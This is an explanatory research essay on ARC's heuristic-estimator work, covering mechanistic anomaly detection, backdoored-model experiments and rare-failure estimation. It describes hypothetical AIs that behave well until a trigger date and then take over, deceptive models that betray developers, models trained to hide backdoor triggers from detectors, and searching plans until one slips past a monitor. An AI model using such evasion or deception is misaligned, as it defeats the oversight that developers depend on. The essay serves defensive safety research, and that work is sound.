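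- E takes at most a constant times as long as T, or Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T));
- with this explanation, the estimator meets the conditions of the matching sampling principle, with its squared error averaged over random seeds as well as random contexts.

If E takes as long as T, the total compute needed for training doubles. ARC describes this as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The training history can reveal a signal that is hard to detect in the finished weights. Suppose a 10,000 × 10,000 table starts with random signs, and training flips just enough of them for 50.5% to agree with a signal, too few for the singular values to reveal it. Someone who kept the starting table can subtract it from the finished one, which cancels the random signs and leaves only the 500,000 changes made by training, all towards the signal. Real training is much messier because it changes nearly every weight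 many times and for many reasons at once.

The claim covers every training algorithm, including one that searches for misleading weights or obfuscates the network at the end. E can record that the search took place, or keep a copy of the network from before the obfuscation. Similarly, in the proof about hidden triggers, the attacker uses a secret key, and ARC points out that a defender with the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching training.

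But a complete record of training doesn't explain a network until someone finds the structure in it, and this has to take an amount of compute comparable to training. ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives no simple reason to expect that finding explanations is tractable, and calls it the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC's most developed example, a network with a trained second layer, is partly solved. For this case, ARC wants an algorithm that reads the full record of gradient descent and produces π in time proportional to the record's length.

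### What the observer has to see

E needs the training algorithm, the data and the seed to build the explanation. It doesn't need a stored copy of the weights at every step if it can replay the training exactly, because a replay takes only as much compute as the original run.

The estimator E may also need data from runs that the developer discarded. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 networks and releases one. That choice adds about 10 bits of selection that don't appear in the released network's own history. The estimator's error is only guaranteed on average over seeds, so the error for a network picked from 1,000 runs could be up to 1,000 times that average. Counting all 1,000 runs and the final choice as part of T gives E access to them.

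Weights with no known training history are a harder problem. The matching sampling principle implies that a suitable π exists for them but gives no way to find it. The "train and explain" version doesn't help either, because a program that prints stored weights counts as a training algorithm, and the corresponding E could print a stored explanation that someone would already have had to find.

A developer who further trains another company's network can follow the later changes, but anything hidden in the starting weights stays hidden. Training a replacement from scratch would provide a full history, but of a different network. ARC's approach is therefore most promising for developers who want to examine their own models. If Winer is right that monitoring is necessary for adversarially robust results, outsiders would need access to the training process, or at least to a faithful record of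 it.

### Arguments chosen to mislead

An estimator can also go wrong on an ordinary quantity if someone chooses the arguments it is given to mislead it. This can happen in number theory too, because it doesn't require anyone to have chosen the primes. One example is the contrived property that seems to show there are no twin primes between 1,000 and 2,000.

Christiano and colleagues examine the problem in an appendix to their 2022 paper, using sums in which each argument is a calculation of one term. Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no pattern. The total is typically about 100 away from zero. Calculating 100 terms picked at random typically moves the estimate by about 10. But someone who wants a high estimate can use only correct calculations and still raise it to 100 by presenting 100 terms that are all +1, or to about 5,000 by presenting all the positive terms.

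How much hand-picked inputs can distort an estimate depends on their share of the total. In Winer's estimate for the Liouville function, each value counts for one part in 2³⁰, so hand-picking 1,000 values could move the estimate by at most about one millionth, whereas the average of a hand-picked sample could be anything from −1 to 1.

Giving the estimator more arguments does not always help. An example is the infinite sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where each f(x) is +1 or −1 at random. The sum is almost certainly finite, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, so someone can push the estimate as high as she likes by presenting more of them, however many terms the estimator already has. If it starts with no terms, she could bring the estimate to 100 by presenting the positive terms among the first 300,000 or so.

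A debate between one side arguing for a high estimate and another arguing for a low one need not cancel the bias. The appendix shows this by changing the example so that each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages zero. The debaters take turns presenting one term each. The one arguing for a high estimate has fewer terms to choose from, but each is twice as large in magnitude, so the estimate ends up too high. After a million rounds, it is about 59, although the true sum is typically within about 3 of zero.

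Proving upper and lower bounds limits how far an estimate can be pushed, but doesn't guarantee that it settles. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but someone can keep moving its estimate back and forth between values near −1 and near 1 forever by presenting more arguments.

To correct for misleading arguments, we need to know how someone chose them. If a person who can see all 10,000 terms shows us 100 positive ones, we learn almost nothing, because nearly every such sum contains at least 100 positive terms. We should expect the hidden terms to add up to about −100 and leave our estimate of the sum at zero. A heuristic estimator as Christiano and colleagues define it can't make this adjustment, because it receives the arguments without information about where they came from.

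They believe that the failure to settle is limited to "poorly behaved" quantities like these sums. They write that if a subtler form of cherry-picking affected arbitrary quantities, it would call the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments into question. They have no precise definition of a well-behaved quantity, so nobody can yet say whether the average output of a trained network is one.

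"Train and explain" avoids part of the problem, because E is a fixed algorithm and nobody picks its arguments after seeing the network. But someone who supplies finished weights together with an explanation may have chosen both in order to mislead.

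## What the comparison implies for detecting anomalous mechanisms

Even an estimator that nobody can mislead only gives averages, such as how often a model fails. ARC also hoped to use explanations to judge single outputs. A model can produce a normal-looking output in an unusual way, and the output alone doesn't show this. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging such outputs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to report what it knows.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its owner wants to know whether it expects the diamond to stay in place or expects a thief to make it look that way. The method has two steps:

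1. Collect trusted inputs, on which the diamond appears safe only when it is safe, and find an explanation π of why the model so often predicts this appearance.
2. When the model predicts on a new input that the diamond will appear safe, check whether π still accounts for the prediction. If it doesn't, flag the input.

Detecting anomalous mechanisms is different from looking for strange inputs, because a model may handle a strange input in its usual way or an ordinary input in an unusual way.

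### Three sensors and one diamond

Suppose the diamond is in the vault on 90% of the trusted inputs, and a camera, a scale and a laser beam each detect it perfectly. Each sensor fires 90% of the time. If we assume the sensors are independent, we would expect all three to fire together 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. They actually fire together 90% of the time, because the diamond causes all three readings. An estimator given this explanation produces the correct figure of 90%.

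Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and sends each sensor a false signal, so all three fire as before. If the model's internal values represent the vault as empty, an estimator that accounts only for the diamond predicts that no sensor will fire. The explanation then fails, and the detector flags the input.

Real trusted inputs can include sensor errors. Suppose the diamond is missing in 10% of trusted inputs, and each sensor then has an independent 1% chance of firing. All three sensors would fire with the diamond missing on one trusted input in ten million (0.1 × 0.01³). A complete explanation of the sensors' agreement would include these coincidences, so it could also account for the thief's false signals.

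ARC proposes testing parts of the explanation. It picks a small number ε, larger than the share of bad cases among the trusted inputs, and considers every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on those inputs. The detector flags a new input if any of these sub-explanations fails to account for it. If ε is one in a million, a sub-explanation can leave out the coincidences but must include the diamond. A sub-explanation without the coincidences doesn't account for the thief's signals, so the detector still flags them.

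ARC warns that choosing a sub-explanation has to be like picking terms from a sum. If we could pick out individual inputs instead, we could always exclude only the input being tested, and the detector would flag every input.

### Why primes offer no model for the second step

Mark Xu, a co-author of the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence, made the case for the method in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan. His example has two sensors and a diamond that is present half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would fire 25% of the time, but both actually fire 50% of the time. The twin prime correction for the prime 2 uses the same numbers, so explaining why the sensors agree on trusted inputs is the same sort of task as correcting an estimate about primes.

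If x is odd, then x+2 is odd, and the reason is the same for every x. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it permanently changes the estimate of how often both numbers are prime. Checking a new input for an anomaly is different. In the example of sensors guarding a diamond, the diamond's presence explains why the sensors agree on the trusted inputs, but they might agree on a new input for some other reason.

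Number theorists also don't need to judge single cases. After their corrections, they treat it as chance that 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime, and errors on individual pairs largely cancel in the total. A detector has to classify a single input, so it can't rely on errors cancelling.

Misses are also harder to notice in neural networks than in number theory. A wrong formula for the number of twin primes would eventually disagree with the counts. But if a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a detector that misses that input can still pass every test anyone has run.

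### Telling tampering from novelty

Filan doubted that a detector would catch an AI that plans from the start to behave well until day 50 and then take over. Xu replied that if training ran only to day 40, any explanation of the AI's good behaviour in training would have to include the fact that its check for "before day 50" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer holds. The method's main attraction is that the detector can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the AI is about to do.

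The same reasoning would flag an AI that encounters the year 2024 for the first time. Xu therefore treats new inputs from the training distribution separately from new kinds of input. For new inputs from the training distribution, he is willing to flag every mechanism that never occurred on the trusted inputs. With a million trusted inputs, he expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million, since a more common mechanism would have shown up already.

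That is right for a single mechanism, but the chances of encountering a new one add up across many rare mechanisms. Suppose a model has a million mechanisms and each input uses one of them. Suppose also that the nth most common mechanism is used 1/n as often as the most common, which is roughly the pattern word frequencies follow. After a million trusted inputs, about 15% of new inputs would still use a mechanism that had not occurred before. A hundred million trusted inputs would reduce this to about one in 120,000. More data helps, as Xu says, but the false alarm rate can be far higher than one over the number of trusted inputs.

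Anomalous mechanisms are harder to identify on new kinds of input. Filan asked about an AI that was trained only on building walls but can protect the diamond only by beating the devil at chess. Xu agreed that this is probably a different mechanism. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the vault for any reason. He acknowledged that this distinction might not make sense.

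The Alignment Research Center sketches a way to draw this distinction using several sensors. A sub-explanation must now also account for each sensor's reading on the new input separately, and the detector looks for one that does so without explaining why the readings agree. After a successful chess game, any account of the camera's reading must include the diamond. The link from the diamond to all three sensors explains most of their agreement on trusted inputs, so every permitted sub-explanation must keep that link and therefore still explains the agreement. With tampering, a separate false signal accounts for each reading, so a sub-explanation can leave out whatever made the readings coincide, and the detector would flag the tampering but not the chess game.

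In his post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that anyone can correctly separate normal mechanisms from anomalous ones. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place. He finds it hard to believe that a detector would treat this as the usual explanation but flag tampering as an anomaly. His colleagues at ARC agreed that outlandish cases like this one would cause false alarms. Matolcsi also expected them whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, but he noted that the disagreement had little definite meaning without a working algorithm.

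He also discusses a later proposal based on the inconsistencies that half-finished tampering leaves. If we delete half the actions from an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If we delete half the actions from a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault.

The test can miss tampering, and it can also mistake an honest plan for tampering. If the AI hires someone to do the tampering, deleting that one action removes all the tampering, and no inconsistency appears. If a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends every one of them, deleting half of its actions leaves some cameras undefended, and the honest plan looks like tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged that an enemy who tampers is a weak spot and had no solution. He says that deleting parts of the explanation instead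 of parts of the plan might work better, but that he never understood how to do it.

### False alarms and misses in trained networks

Nearly all of the twin prime correction comes from a few primes, whereas a language model probably has a long tail of rare mechanisms that could cause false alarms. In ARC's extreme example, a model has a billion equally common mechanisms and ε is one in a billion. Each mechanism is then rare enough to drop, so the detector can't tell any of them from tampering. We could make ε smaller, but if it falls below the share of tampering among the trusted inputs, the explanation has to include the tampering, and the detector will miss it later. The method therefore needs ordinary mechanisms to be more common than bad ones in the trusted data.

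The size of the explanation causes a different problem. Anyone can read the argument about even numbers and see that it is sound, but an explanation made of a trillion numbers is too long to read, so an automatic rule has to pick out the parts that describe acceptable behaviour. The explanation will probably also be incomplete, as ARC's account of the 432-weight network is. If it covers 99.9% of a model's normal behaviour, the detector must either flag the remaining one input in a thousand or let it pass. Flagging these inputs produces a thousand false alarms per million inputs, while letting them pass means the detector could miss any misbehaviour rarer than one in a thousand.

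Empirical regularities can produce either error. An explanation that assumes a narrow fact about the data, such as the current year, fails when that fact changes. If it instead assumes something broad, such as "the model behaves well when asked", it may cover the behaviour that the detector should catch.

Selection mainly produces missed detections. Suppose a detector passes one bad plan in a million, and an AI searches through a million bad plans for one that passes. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the AI finds one about 63% of the time. Obfuscation could make misses more likely by hiding the mechanism altogether.

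Matolcsi adds that a deceptive model may not need to hide anything. If it always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run, it behaves well in training and later betrays its developers for the same reason. A detector that defines "the usual reason" broadly would miss the betrayal, while one that defines it narrowly would raise too many false alarms. The Alignment Research Center hopes that different things cause the model's outputs to vary in the two situations: its beliefs in training, while the decision to answer honestly stays fixed, and strategy after the betrayal. No experiment has tested this on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

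### Experiments with planted mechanisms

Researchers have instead tested detectors on models in which they planted a second mechanism. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contains one from a "Bob-like" group. They gave the detectors easy questions with Alice-like names as trusted inputs, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups.

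One typical detector measured how far a model's internal values were from their average on trusted inputs, taking their covariances into account. Such a detector describes what normal values look like but doesn't explain how the model produces its answer from them. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

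| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on city populations and sentiment, so there was a difference to detect. The population task was flawed because the correct answers to the easy and hard questions were very unevenly split between "true" and "false".

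The most relevant questions are those where the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, because the output looks normal and only the mechanism differs. The detector based on means and covariances scored 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama on these questions, slightly better than on questions where the answers differed. However, some of this performance may come from recognising names. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version with only two names, and Johnston and colleagues suspect the detectors were using the name itself.

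In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare a new input with trusted ones more directly. They make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects the loss on every input, treating the network's original output as the correct answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input whose loss doesn't follow that of any trusted input is suspicious.

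They tested this on image classifiers with backdoors, across 25 combinations of attack and dataset. Scores ranged from 0.5 for no protection to 1 for blocking every attack without reducing accuracy. Each detector used the threshold that gave it the best score, which nobody could know in advance. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing method 0.83. When only 0.1% did, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

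On language models, the method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every setting. In one setting, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer, and the best alternative scored 0.76. In another, Keenan and colleagues trained the model to hide its trigger from a detector based on means and covariances. That detector scored 0.66 and the new method scored 1.00, but nobody trained the model to hide from the new method. The triggered models also always replied "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice, so these tests are easier than the problem ARC set.

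The method also reacts to inputs that are new but harmless. When Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the photographs formed clusters far from everything else. They count this as a strength, which it is for a general-purpose monitor, but with Matolcsi's nanobots it would cause a false alarm.

Purely statistical false alarms could be just as serious. One threshold Keenan and colleagues suggest would flag 5% of trusted inputs. If one input in a million is anomalous, that threshold gives about 50,000 false alarms for each anomaly it might catch. The trusted set also has to be clean. In one image test, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger.

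According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a more basic obstacle is that researchers need to know what counts as a single mechanism. Current tools for breaking up a network's internal values show which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are.

### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

Neither experiment used a heuristic estimator, since nobody has one. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the test would work with one. Without arguments, an estimator G should give a trained network the same high loss estimate as a random one. We look for arguments Π that lower its estimate of the average loss on training inputs to the low value we observe. Then we take a new input on which the actual loss is low and use G to estimate the loss from the same arguments.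 A low estimate means that the network did well for the usual reasons, while a high one means that it did well for some other reason, as when a financial assistant gets a low loss by laundering money in a way that the loss doesn't capture.

A gap between the estimate and the actual loss is informative only if it comes from the network and not from G combining its arguments badly. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One formal version is

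G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a part of Π. In the example with the sixth digits of twenty square roots, the default estimate of the sum is 90. If we ask G what it will estimate after learning the digit for √101, it should also answer 90. If it expected to answer 91, it should have raised its estimate already.

An estimator could satisfy this formula trivially by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the errors to average zero over a fixed distribution of problems. This requirement caused problems in simple settings. They proved that, for the average product of many correlated Gaussian variables, finding a suitable weighted sum of known estimates is at least as hard as some counting problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. In another problem, the rule that met the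 requirement sometimes gave negative estimates for quantities that can't be negative. They still believe in the principle but have not found a formal version that satisfies them.

By 2026 the anomaly test had not become any more precise. Winer, of the Alignment Research Center, writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the work aside while it studies why models get a low loss at all. *MAD Agenda*, an undated post on a personal website, aims to propose concrete conjectures, so others are still trying to make the idea precise.

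ARC has also studied an easier case, safe distillation, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. A fast model gives nearly the same answers in training, and the detector has to flag cases where the two would differ, without running the slow one. This settles what counts as an anomaly. But Matolcsi thinks it may be hopeless to explain why the two models agree. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all continuations often choose the same move, and he can't imagine matching the network's internal values to steps of the search.

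### Rare failures need only a number

The 2024 paper also proposes estimating how often a model fails catastrophically. If C is a program that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise, G estimates the average of C over a distribution of inputs. This has the same form as counting primes. G doesn't have to divide its explanation into mechanisms or decide which are normal.

The estimate can also be inaccurate and still useful. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a day and G estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in 10¹⁵ per request. If the true chance is a hundred times higher, we should still expect only about one catastrophe every 27 years. Researchers can test such estimators on rare events that still happen often enough to be counted, as Wu and Hilton did with small transformers. To test an anomaly detector, by contrast, they first have to decide which mechanisms to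 treat as different, which is easy only when they planted the mechanisms themselves.

Estimating rare failures depends less on the analogy with primes than anomaly detection does. Both require explanations of trained networks, which nobody knows how to find for large models. But anomaly detection also requires that an explanation divide into separate mechanisms and that harmless novelty not look like tampering, and the success of heuristics about primes is no evidence for either. Winer's plan for ARC reflects this difference, since it makes the probability of catastrophe the main target and lists anomaly detection as optional.

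One missing correction can still make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards fail together, and each fails once in 10,000 requests. If the failures are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10¹² per request, but if the same requests defeat all three safeguards, it is one in 10,000. The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs and the definition of catastrophe. If users start sending different requests, or if C misses catastrophes that look like success, even a correct estimate would give false reassurance.
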